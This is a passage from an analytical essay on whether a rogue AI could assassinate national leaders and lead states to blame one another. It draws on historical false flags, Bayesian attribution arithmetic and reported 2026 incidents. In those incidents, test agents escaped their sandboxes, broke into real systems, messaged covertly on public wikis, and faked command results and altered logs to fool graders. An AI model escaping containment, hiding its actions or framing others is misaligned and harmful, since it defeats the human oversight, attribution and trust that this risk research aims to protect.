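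An accident exposed the network before anyone had to test the false story. If the device had not caught fire, historians might still attribute the fires to unknown Egyptian extremists. The affair also provides little evidence about whether such a deception can start a war, since the fires were small and the aim was to keep British troops where they were.

### The forged clues in the 2018 Olympics attack

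On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive computer program began to spread through the organisers' networks. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer. It shut down the Games' website and Wi-Fi, and some seats at the ceremony stayed empty because spectators could not print their tickets.

Within days, security companies had found links to hackers from several countries. Later that month, Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the American company Cisco, reviewed the clues. Some of the code closely resembled that of the Lazarus Group, hackers whom many researchers believe to be North Korean. An Israeli company, Intezer Labs, had found that 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by a group it linked to China. But that tool was based on a program anyone could download, and other companies had already published the features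 that pointed to Lazarus, so anyone could have copied them. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that nobody could identify the attacker from the software alone. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had suggested five days after the attack that such a mixture of clues might be the sign of a false flag.

Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then found what looked like proof. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* explains that programming tools leave traces in the finished file, which can work like a fingerprint. The fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer matched Lazarus perfectly and matched no other file the company knew. Some of the researchers still had doubts, because North Korea had no obvious reason to spoil a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending, and the attackers'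 habits differed from those of Lazarus. When the researchers checked the fingerprint by hand against the code it was supposed to describe, the two did not match, so somebody had forged it. They also found a copy of the program without the forgery, which the attackers had apparently altered in a hurry on the day.

This success is less reassuring than it seems. The Kaspersky team rechecked a perfect match partly because the result made no sense. If the forged clue had pointed to a state with an obvious motive, fewer people would have seen a need to check it. After a decapitation strike, investigators in Washington might examine forged evidence against China less closely than forged evidence against a state with no obvious motive, such as Belgium.

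Forged evidence against a state can do a lot to clear that state if investigators detect the forgery. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have forged clues against itself, expecting experts to notice, but thought this unlikely because an attacker can hardly judge in advance how skilled the investigators will be. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50% chance that North Korea was responsible. If North Korea would forge clues against itself in 2% of its attacks, and anyone else would forge clues against North Korea in 20% of theirs, discovering the forgery cuts the probability of North Korean guilt to about 9%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a rogue AI that wanted two states to fight might do better to leave no clues.

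Learning that someone had framed North Korea did not reveal who had done it. Kaspersky noticed some habits typical of a Russian-speaking group, but thought someone might be framing that group too. About two weeks after the attack, anonymous American officials blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and described the North Korean disguise, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’*. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced, pointing out in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018) that the evidence was classified, so nobody outside the government could check it.

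A formal accusation took far longer, coming 32 months after the attack. On 15 October 2020, an American grand jury indicted six GRU officers for hacking operations that included Olympic Destroyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Four days later, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) confirmed for the first time that the GRU unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

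The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the forger behind a digital false flag may not expect to fool intelligence services, which have sources besides the hacked computers, and may only want to weaken public confidence in the accusation and so the political will to respond. After a decapitation strike, an intelligence service might become privately convinced within weeks that the rival was innocent, but be unable to publish its reasons without exposing its sources. A cautious new leader could still act on the service's advice, but an angry parliament or public would have to take it on trust.

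### Mistakes that needed no deceiver

In 1998, the Pentagon blamed Iraq for computer intrusions that it later traced to three teenagers, a case that investigators named Solar Sunrise. The teenagers had routed their attacks through Abu Dhabi to hide where they were, not to frame Iraq. Before investigators found them, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, had warned President Clinton that Iraq might be responsible.

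About three and a half weeks after the first intrusion, the FBI searched the homes of the two teenagers who lived in California. The teenagers were not especially careful, which helped the investigation. The intrusions misled the Pentagon mostly because they coincided with its preparations to strike Iraq. A rogue AI could deliberately time an attack to have the same effect, without forging any evidence.

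Investigators corrected a much more dangerous mistake within about a day. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member whose allies have promised to help defend it. Ukraine's President Zelensky also blamed Russia. The Polish foreign ministry called the missile Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador.

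The description "Russian-made" was weak evidence of who had fired the missile, because Ukraine was defending itself with Soviet-designed missiles. President Biden said within hours that its trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had gone astray, and the Associated Press withdrew its report. Zelensky continued for a time to deny that the missile was Ukrainian.

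NATO could correct the error quickly because its aircraft and radars were already watching that part of the sky, and investigators had a crater and wreckage to examine. Its leaders also had good reason to hope that Russia was not responsible, since a Russian strike might have drawn them into the war. A government whose president has just died would probably want to avoid a nuclear war just as much, but it would be unlikely to have a radar track of the killer.

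### Nord Stream

The sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines is the best recent example of what can happen when an attacker does not claim responsibility. Explosions on 26 September 2022 wrecked three of the four pipes that ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. According to the Associated Press's *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026), several Western countries initially blamed Russia, while Russia accused American and British intelligence agencies. Each side blamed an existing adversary. Russia was a natural suspect because it had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier and had recently cut off the gas, although its state company was the main owner of the pipelines.

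Suspicion shifted slowly. The press reported in March 2023 that investigators were looking at a pro-Ukrainian group and a hired yacht. Sweden and Denmark closed their inquiries in February 2024 without publicly naming a culprit. Germany continued its inquiry, and in August 2025 Italian police arrested Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, on a German warrant.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, described the evidence against Kuznietsov when it refused to release him in December 2025. BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025) relates that a crew of seven used forged papers, sailed from the German island of Rügen on the yacht *Andromeda*, and tried to hide their route. In January 2023 investigators found traces below deck of the same military explosives that had damaged the pipes. Witnesses had seen diving equipment being unloaded from the yacht, and a driver had taken several of the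 crew back to Ukraine. Polish border guards had a record of one passenger's false passport, and experts were almost certain that its photograph showed Kuznietsov.

Nearly all of this evidence exists because people had to hire a boat, cross borders and appear in front of witnesses, which an AI working alone would not have to do. The court thought a foreign state had very probably directed the sabotage, because of the military explosives, the quality of the false documents, the skill of the team and the political motive. This reasoning could go badly wrong if the attacker were an AI. Skill and an apparent political motive would be just as visible in a worldwide decapitation strike, and investigators who reasoned the same way would conclude that a government had ordered it.

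Prosecutors charged Kuznietsov on 30 June 2026 (European Pravda, *Germany*, 2026). They say he and six accomplices acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities, to stop the gas for good and deprive Russia of money for its war (Ford, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*, 2026). Kuznietsov denies involvement. Ukraine also denies involvement, and its prosecutor general proposed a joint investigation with Germany a week after the charges (Taha, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*, 2026).

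The Nord Stream trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. The defendant's lawyers argued that Ukrainian secrecy law prevented him, as a serving soldier, from defending himself, but on 27 October the court refused to end the case (Associated Press, *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream*, 2026). *Следствие подвели* (Boikov and Kostina, 2026), an article in the Russian pro-government newspaper Izvestia, reports that by early December the judges had held almost a third of the planned hearings, which run until June 2027, and had set no date for a verdict. A second suspect is fighting extradition from Croatia, and Poland has refused to hand over another (DW, *Germany*, 2026).

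If the prosecutors are right, Russia was wrongly suspected for several months even though the attackers planted no evidence against it. This is the strongest historical support for step 3, the claim that survivors suspect the rivals they already have. It also suggests that the initial list of suspects can be too narrow, since many people at first hardly considered Ukraine, a close partner of Germany.

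Nord Stream is much weaker evidence for step 4. No Western government attacked Russia over the pipelines while it was the chief suspect, and Germany remained one of Ukraine's biggest military backers after its own prosecutors had accused Ukrainian authorities. But the explosions killed nobody and the pipes were not delivering gas at the time, so governments could tolerate years of doubt about who was responsible more easily than they could after the murder of a president.

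### Successes that nobody has discovered

Deceptions that were never discovered are missing from the record, as are undiscovered mistakes about leaders' deaths. The failure of both third-party deceptions described here to produce lasting blame is therefore weak evidence that such deceptions rarely work.

Successful deceptions that remain hidden can distort the record a great deal. Suppose that outsiders have tried to frame other states 100 times and succeeded in 50, and that historians eventually learn the truth about 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. They would know of 45 failures and five successes, and would think that one attempt in ten works when the true figure is one in two. If they learned of half the successes instead, they would put the figure at about 36%, which is much closer to the truth. The reliability of the known record therefore depends on how often successful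 deceptions are later discovered.

There is some reason to think that many false flags by states eventually come to light. Naujocks testified about Gleiwitz, a conspirator wrote about Mukden, and Soviet archives and an American declassification programme produced further revelations. Generations of historians would also study a deception that started a major war, so it should be harder to hide than a few fires in Alexandria. But these past discoveries took between six years and several decades. They depended on people who talked, regimes that fell and governments that kept files, none of which would help to expose a rogue AI acting alone.

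A third country's deception may have started at least one war, though nobody has proved it. In June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, unidentified aircraft bombed the Hungarian city of Kassa, now Košice in Slovakia. Hungary blamed the Soviet Union and declared war the next day. Historians still disagree about whether the aircraft were Soviet, German or Romanian. If Germany sent them, it drew Hungary into the war by framing the Soviet Union. But Hungary's military leaders already wanted to join Germany's campaign, so the bombing may have given them a pretext, whoever was responsible.

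Most of the deceptions historians do know about were also the work of states that wanted to fight the war themselves. A state that stages a pretext can choose its target, prepare its army and invade whether or not anyone believes it. An outsider has to rely on two other governments to do the fighting, and either can do nothing if it doubts the story. The success of the pretexts of the 1930s is therefore almost no evidence of how well an AI could start a war between the United States and China.

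The poor record of forged evidence is only a weak objection to the simplest form of the decapitation argument, in which the AI forges nothing. The Pentagon suspected Iraq, and Western governments suspected Russia, without anyone forging evidence to mislead them. But an attacker that plants no evidence cannot control whom the victims blame. The Nord Stream attack took place during a war, when there was one obvious suspect. An AI that struck leaders in many countries could not count on all the victims suspecting the same state, or on each victim suspecting the state it was most likely to fight.

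## What simultaneous deaths in many capitals would tell investigators

A suspect's own losses do not always clear it. Western governments suspected Russia of the Nord Stream sabotage even though the pipelines were largely Russian property. But it is much harder to believe that a government would sacrifice its own president than that it would sacrifice idle pipelines for some political purpose. This difference is the basis of the strongest objection to the decapitation argument.

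A state that kills a rival's leaders normally wants to gain something while the rival is in disorder. If the leaders of every major power died in the same hour, all of those powers would be in disorder and none could take advantage of the others. The attacker would also have to be able to operate inside countries whose security services distrust each other, and be willing to make enemies of all of them on one day. Successors who reasoned this way would see their rivals as fellow victims instead of suspects, and step 3 would fail.

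### Adding the other capitals to the calculation

The priors here are the posteriors from the earlier calculation, which considered the murder of only one president. The new evidence is that leaders in all the other major capitals, including the rival's, reportedly died in the same hour. Each likelihood is the chance that a suspect who had killed this president would also have produced that pattern. The numbers are again invented for illustration.

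Suppose the investigators believe the reports of deaths in the rival's capital. A guilty rival would hardly ever kill its own leaders, so its likelihood is 0.01. Few human groups could strike all the capitals at once, or would want to, so theirs is 0.02. An AI that saw governments in general as an obstacle might well do so, and its likelihood is 0.5. If the investigators instead think the rival may have staged or exaggerated its losses, the rival's likelihood rises to 0.1 and the others stay the same.

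| Suspect | Prior | Likelihood if losses believed | Posterior | Likelihood if losses doubted | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Other humans | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rogue AI | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

If investigators believe the rival's losses are real, the AI goes from an unlikely suspect to the leading one. If they doubt the losses, the rival remains the leading suspect by a wide margin. The two are equally suspect when the rival's likelihood is about 0.027, so investigators would still suspect the rival most unless they thought a staged loss quite improbable.

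The 0.5 for the AI is the least certain number, because nobody has seen how a rogue AI with such aims would behave. If it were 0.1, the rival would remain the chief suspect at 0.60 even if investigators believed its losses were real, and the AI would reach only 0.32. The result also depends on the starting suspicion. In the earlier example of a quieter year, where the AI would start from 0.15, the same pattern would raise it to 0.85 if investigators believed the rival's losses were real, and to 0.58 even if they did not. Proof of the rival's losses is therefore most valuable during a crisis, when the two governments are least likely to let each other check.

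None of this helps investigators who never considered an AI as a suspect. Their probability that the rival was responsible would fall only from 0.94 to 0.89, even if they fully believed that its losses were real, because the pattern is nearly as hard to explain with other humans as with the rival. Given their list of suspects, the whole event had only about a 1% chance of happening. A careful analyst would take that as a sign that the list was incomplete, but a hurried one might conclude that the rival was more ruthless than anyone had thought.

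### Whether each side can verify the other's dead

The likelihood of 0.1 for a rival whose losses are in doubt is the sum of a 0.01 chance that a guilty rival really would lose its leaders in this way and a 0.09 chance that it would fake the losses convincingly. Inspection reduces only the second part. Suppose inspectors found nothing wrong. If they could expose half of all fakes, the rival's posterior would drop from 0.78 to 0.66. If they could expose nine in ten, it would drop to about 0.40, and the AI's would be 0.57. The AI would become the leading suspect once inspectors could expose a little over four fakes in five.

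That is a high standard for governments that would be guarding their surviving officials from everyone, including foreign doctors. Recent events in Iran show how hard it can be to establish a leader's condition from outside. American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and senior commanders, and a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him in early March. The strikes had badly wounded Mojtaba, and six months later Iranians had neither seen nor heard him, according to *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). There had been rumours that he was dead too. In The Jewish Chronicle's *‘I’ve never met supreme leader,’ says Iranian foreign minister* (2026), the minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested that very few officials had met him.

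In August an Iranian news agency released video of Khamenei talking to several people, but it did not settle the matter. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) notes that the agency did not give the date or place, or identify the people around him. Israel National News's *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reported that in December Araghchi said he still had not met Khamenei but insisted that Khamenei was in full control. Foreign intelligence services may have known much more than the public.

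After a decapitation strike, outsiders might suspect that a leader whom officials had declared dead was still alive. Analysts would normally dismiss that suspicion, because a president who pretends to be dead can't give speeches, meet allies or face down rivals at home. But Iranian officials maintain that their supreme leader has run a country at war for nine months without appearing in public, though outsiders have wondered whether he is dead. If the officials are right, a suspicious analyst could argue that a leader falsely declared dead might also govern from a bunker.

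The pretence would become harder to keep up with time, because real deaths set off struggles over the succession in which people gain and lose offices, and a government would have to imitate those too. A false death would also be much harder to stage in a country with a free press, where hospital staff talk to reporters and political opponents would be eager to expose a fraud. The more secretive of two rivals could therefore become confident that the other's leaders were dead, while the other could not be as sure about the secretive government's leaders. On the illustrative numbers, the secretive government would put the chance of its rival's guilt at 0.26, while the rival would put the chance of the secretive government's guilt at 0.78, and one frightened government is enough to start a war.

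### Why the pattern might come too late or mislead

Each government would learn of its own loss first. For some minutes or hours, the successors would know only that their president was dead and that nobody in the rival capital was answering the phone. They could take the silence as a sign that the rival was preparing for war. The CIA had the same fear in 1963, when it could not find Khrushchev.

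A rival might also hide its losses to avoid inviting an attack. North Korea kept Kim Jong-il's death secret for two days in December 2011, and South Korea's intelligence service apparently learned of it from the television announcement. Most governments could not keep such a secret that long, and news of a dozen simultaneous deaths would quickly leak somewhere. The main danger is therefore what a government might do in the first hours.

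Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the final probability, but it matters greatly if a government acts halfway through, on the interim probability of 0.90. Jervis argued that people also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Officials who had spent the morning preparing to respond to an attack by the rival might dismiss that afternoon's news of its leaders' deaths as a trick.

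The pattern might also be incomplete. Twelve independent attacks, each with a 90% chance of success, would all succeed only about 28% of the time. Some leaders would probably survive through luck, illness or a change of schedule, and the least harmed country would then look guilty. Suppose the attack on the rival's leader fails and nobody notices the attempt. The likelihood of this pattern if the AI was responsible is then 0.05, which is the earlier 0.5 multiplied by the one-in-ten chance of that failure. If a guilty rival had the same 0.05 chance of attacking every other capital and sparing its own, the posterior probability of its guilt would be about 0.95, higher than before anyone had heard about the other deaths.

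A visible failure would help the rival more, since a wounded president and a recovered device are evidence of an attack. It might help investigators even more, because they could examine something the attacker had not meant to leave behind. Still, a government could fake a narrow escape far more easily than a death, and suspicious neighbours would know that.

Even if the deaths were genuine, the people who benefited from them might remain under suspicion. Somebody would be promoted in every capital, and foreign analysts would notice if the rival's new leader were a general whom the dead president had been about to dismiss. Such suspicions can be reasonable, as the French experts' findings on the Rwandan missile showed. But a coup would explain the other leaders' deaths poorly, because a general who wants to take over his own country has no need to kill a dozen foreign leaders, and doing so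 would multiply the chances of discovery.

Suspecting a domestic faction might do more harm inside each country than between countries. Officials who thought a colleague had arranged the murder would be busy investigating each other and slow to let anyone share files with a foreign government. That would support the shorter version of the argument, which does not require a war.

RAND's exercise is the closest thing to a test of whether a worldwide attack would turn suspicion away from rivals. All four groups considered China a suspect even though the attacks were worldwide and the players had some prompting to think of AI. Smith and colleagues describe a first turn in which the government is already considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. The exercise is limited as evidence against the objection, though it appears to count against it, because a cyberattack does not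 kill a state's leaders and the players had no dead Chinese leaders to account for. It was also sensible to ask about China, and doing so is far from deciding that China was guilty.

Investigators who correctly concluded that an AI was responsible might still suspect that a rival state was running it. The pattern of deaths would then have changed their view of the weapon used, but they would still blame the same state.

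### The anarchist killings and the pager attacks

Governments have faced the murder of leaders in several countries before, but over years rather than within an hour. Italian anarchists killed the French president, Sadi Carnot, in 1894, the Spanish prime minister, Antonio Cánovas del Castillo, in 1897, Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898 and King Umberto I of Italy in 1900. For anyone looking for a guilty state, the killers' nationality was an obvious link to Italy. Crowds in Lyon, where Carnot died, looted and burned Italian businesses for three days and tried to force their way into the Italian consulate.

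In November 1898, two months after the assassination of Empress Elisabeth of Austria, delegates from 21 countries met in Rome to discuss defending themselves against anarchists. They agreed to set up special bodies to watch suspects, and drafted resolutions on explosives, anarchist propaganda and membership of anarchist groups. Their governments disagreed about much else, but they could see that the same people were trying to kill all their rulers.

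This is the best historical support for the objection, but the delegates in Rome did not have to infer a common enemy from the list of the dead. The police had caught the killers, who had acted in the name of a movement that governments already knew and feared. The Lyon riots also suggest that a new leader who was privately sure of a rival's innocence might face a public that still suspected the rival.

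A 2024 attack in Lebanon is closer to the decapitation scenario in method, because it was covert, struck many people at once and came without a claim of responsibility. At about 3:30 pm on 17 September, pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded across the country, killing at least nine people and wounding around 2,800. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Michigan Public's *Hezbollah pagers explode across Lebanon, causing thousands of injuries* (2024) reports that Hezbollah and Lebanese officials blamed Israel within hours of the first explosions. Israel's military declined to comment, but an American official said Israel had privately told Washington afterwards that it was responsible.

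Hezbollah blamed Israel for the pager attack before it knew how the attack had worked. It promised Israel "its fair punishment" while it was still investigating the cause. L'Orient Today reported that diplomats and security officials were speculating at the time about both overheated batteries and a compromised supply chain. The most tangible clue, the brand name on the wreckage, did nothing to divert suspicion from Israel, though it belonged to a Taiwanese company whose founder said a European firm had designed and made the pagers.

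The victims' identity was the decisive evidence in the 2024 pager attack in Lebanon. They were mostly members of Hezbollah, which had been exchanging fire with Israel for almost a year. Jamaica Observer's *Pager blasts kill 9, injure 2,800 in Lebanon* (2024) reports that Israel had broadened its war aims to include the fight against Hezbollah only hours before the attack. The same day, Israel's internal security agency had announced that it had foiled a Hezbollah plot to kill a former senior official with a remotely detonated bomb, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Israel was the one obvious enemy of Hezbollah with the skill to carry out the attack, and about eight weeks later its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told his cabinet that he had approved it. DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) describes this as the first explicit Israeli claim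 of responsibility.

Hezbollah accused Israel while the method was still a mystery, and it would very probably have done so just as quickly if someone else had been responsible, because it had few suspects. The case therefore doesn't prove that a covert attack on this scale cannot stay anonymous. After a decapitation strike, a government that looked only at its own dead would also have few suspects, and could reach a confident and wrong answer in an afternoon. If it looked at all the dead together, it would need to find an enemy common to every victim, and no state would fit easily.

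### The attacker's dilemma

The objection exposes a weakness in the scenario that none of the replies removes. A strike on every major government produces the strange pattern that makes states unlikely culprits. A strike on only some governments looks more like an ordinary act of war, but the others still have leaders to direct their intelligence services. Those governments could investigate, pass messages between the victims and urge them to wait.

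A surviving government that was falsely accused of the strike would know that someone else did it, with a certainty that forensic work could not give its accusers. It would have every reason to find the real attacker before the accusers retaliated. Its denials might not convince anyone, since a guilty government would make them too, but its investigators could rule out the main suspect from the start. This advantage would be smaller after a complete strike, because the new leaders might not be entirely sure what the old ones, or a secret department that reported only to the old ones, had been planning.

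The dilemma also affects the probability of the whole argument, because step 3 becomes less likely the more completely step 1 succeeds. If a complete strike reduced the chance of step 3 from the 80% in the opening illustration to 50%, the total would fall from about 33% to about 20%. A more limited strike might make step 3 more likely again, but if it spared several capable governments, it might not meet step 1's requirement that enough governments lose the capacity to respond.

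The choice might be less clear-cut in practice, because an attack meant to be complete could partly fail and leave a pattern that incriminates an innocent state. An attacker could not rely on that, since it would not control which leaders survived. The shorter form of the argument is less exposed to the dilemma, because governments might agree that no ordinary rival could have done this and still refuse to let each other examine the bodies. Without those examinations, doubts about whether some deaths were staged would remain.

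## What it takes to identify an AI as the attacker

Even after ruling out every ordinary rival, a government would need positive evidence that an AI had killed its leaders. Its investigators would have to find out whether a machine had run the attack, whose machine it was, and whether anyone had ordered it to attack. Answering one of these questions would not settle the next. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation in which hackers had used its model, Claude. Smith (2025), writing in Fortune, relays the company's description of it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so investigators who stopped after identifying the American model would have blamed the wrong country.

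*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a legal proposal about autonomous cyber weapons. Technical attribution uses several independent pieces of forensic evidence to identify the state whose system carried out an operation. Operational attribution uses a record authorising the system's use to identify who deployed it. Command attribution requires proof that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

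Technical evidence can identify the state behind a cyberattack without showing who authorised it. NotPetya, a destructive program, spread from Ukraine to 65 countries in 2017. Malik and colleagues consider its technical attribution resolved because an American indictment set out the evidence against Russian military intelligence, but no public record shows who authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine. The technical evidence that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet is also strong, but no authorisation for it has become public in 16 years.

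These levels fit a rogue AI badly. The technical level assumes that the system belonged to some state. At the command level, investigators would find no orders whether nobody commanded the AI or a state kept its orders secret. Malik and colleagues judge command attribution unresolvable for Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into American infrastructure that the US government blames on China, because no public record documents the Chinese chain of command. If a rogue AI attacked, a suspicious government could likewise conclude that a state had given orders and hidden them.

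### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented attempt to answer all three questions began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a sealed environment with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

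Hugging Face established within days that a machine had run the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system of AI agents that took many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It did not know which model the attacker had used or who was running it.

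Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity on the company's research network, but they did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.

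The next day they found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the keys because its attacker had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack* covers the 21 July public confirmation.

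The server name was a good clue but not proof, because OpenAI might have been another of the attacker's victims. The files in OpenAI's possession ruled that out.

OpenAI might have recognised the problem sooner. On 27 June, after an alert, its staff found that agents in a test were misusing an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of the store, and they took it offline. Testing resumed two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the agents' messages. A developer can evidently have much of the evidence and still not realise how dangerous its agents have become.

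People still argued about the third question after OpenAI published its account. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* discusses an article which denied that the models had gone rogue at all. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and had removed safeguards that normally restrained them. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but a foreign government that distrusted the company could use the same facts to argue that they had done roughly what it asked.

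### The Medicare portal

Australia's government took much longer to learn that an OpenAI agent had been in one of its systems. On 19 June 2026, an agent assigned to research medical spending retrieved non-public data from a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

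OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and confirmed on 15 September that the website had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email, and three months after the agent had entered the system.

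Security researchers then questioned whether the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived code from the website directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The files the agent had supposedly written to the server could have been chart images, which the site generated for ordinary visitors.

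OpenAI's email describes a more serious incident, in which the model found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. The email is fairly strong evidence of an intrusion, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own model's misconduct. But when Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not check the email's account. People still disagreed about what the agent had done, even though everyone agreed that it was OpenAI's.

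### Who noticed first

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models, and it discovered that they had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

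UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

Outsiders did better at identifying a swarm of agents that exchanged messages on public websites. In May 2026 agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Willison recounts that a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. This timing is better evidence of a link to OpenAI than the account names, which anyone could have chosen.

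Volunteers then searched for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere, and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that the volunteers could read what the agents had posted but mostly could not tell who was running them. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) does attribute agents on more than ten further sites to OpenAI, citing six independent investigations. Recognising that an AI had acted was easier than identifying who was running it.

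| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until the operator became known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic | About seven months |
| German wiki | A moderator, who took it for spam | More than three months, publicly |

In all the break-ins in the table, the developer's records established whose agents were responsible. This is encouraging because searching those records does not require an informant or an intercepted phone call. But these developers were willing to help. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI's cooperation. Nobody had died, the agents had not tried to frame a state, and the companies could admit fault without fear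 of starting a war.

The break-ins also took place entirely on computers, whereas investigators of a decapitation strike would start with bodies. They would have to trace whatever killed the victims back to a computer before anyone's logs could help.

### A developer who is unaware, destroyed or disbelieved

A developer might search its records in good faith and miss the culprit, as Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, so denials from every developer would not clear them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators are 90% sure an AI from one of the large developers killed the leaders, and that each developer's search has a 90% chance of exposing its own model if that model was responsible. If every search finds nothing, the investigators should still be about 47% sure that one of those models did it. An AI that had moved to other computers might also leave little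 trace in its developer's records, and the makers of a downloadable model have no record of what other people's copies do.

An AI willing to kill heads of government might also destroy the records that could expose it. The agents in the Hugging Face case sometimes tried to falsify theirs. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 96 of these showed false results because agents had pretended to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them succeed in altering the original source of the transcripts.

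Most of this tampering was meant to fool automatic graders, and the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. An AI hiding a murder would have more reason to deceive people and might be better at it. Even if it erased all of its developer's records, the victims' records might survive. Hugging Face's logs, for example, were enough to show that a machine had attacked it, and they contained a lead to the operator.

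A developer that found evidence that its AI had carried out the strike would still have to persuade a foreign government. Its admission that the AI was its own would be believable, since few companies would falsely admit that their AI had murdered a president. Its claim that nobody had ordered the attack would be much less believable. If the American government had used a company's AI to kill China's leaders, both the government and the company would have strong reason to call it a malfunction, so Beijing would learn little from that explanation.

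Beijing would want to examine the records, and some of them might be secret. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a way to hold states accountable for such weapons, under which accusers should not rely on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. The same principle applies to a state that denies responsibility, because a government that has lost its president is unlikely to accept that nobody gave an order if it cannot inspect the evidence.

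### Whether AI makes attribution harder

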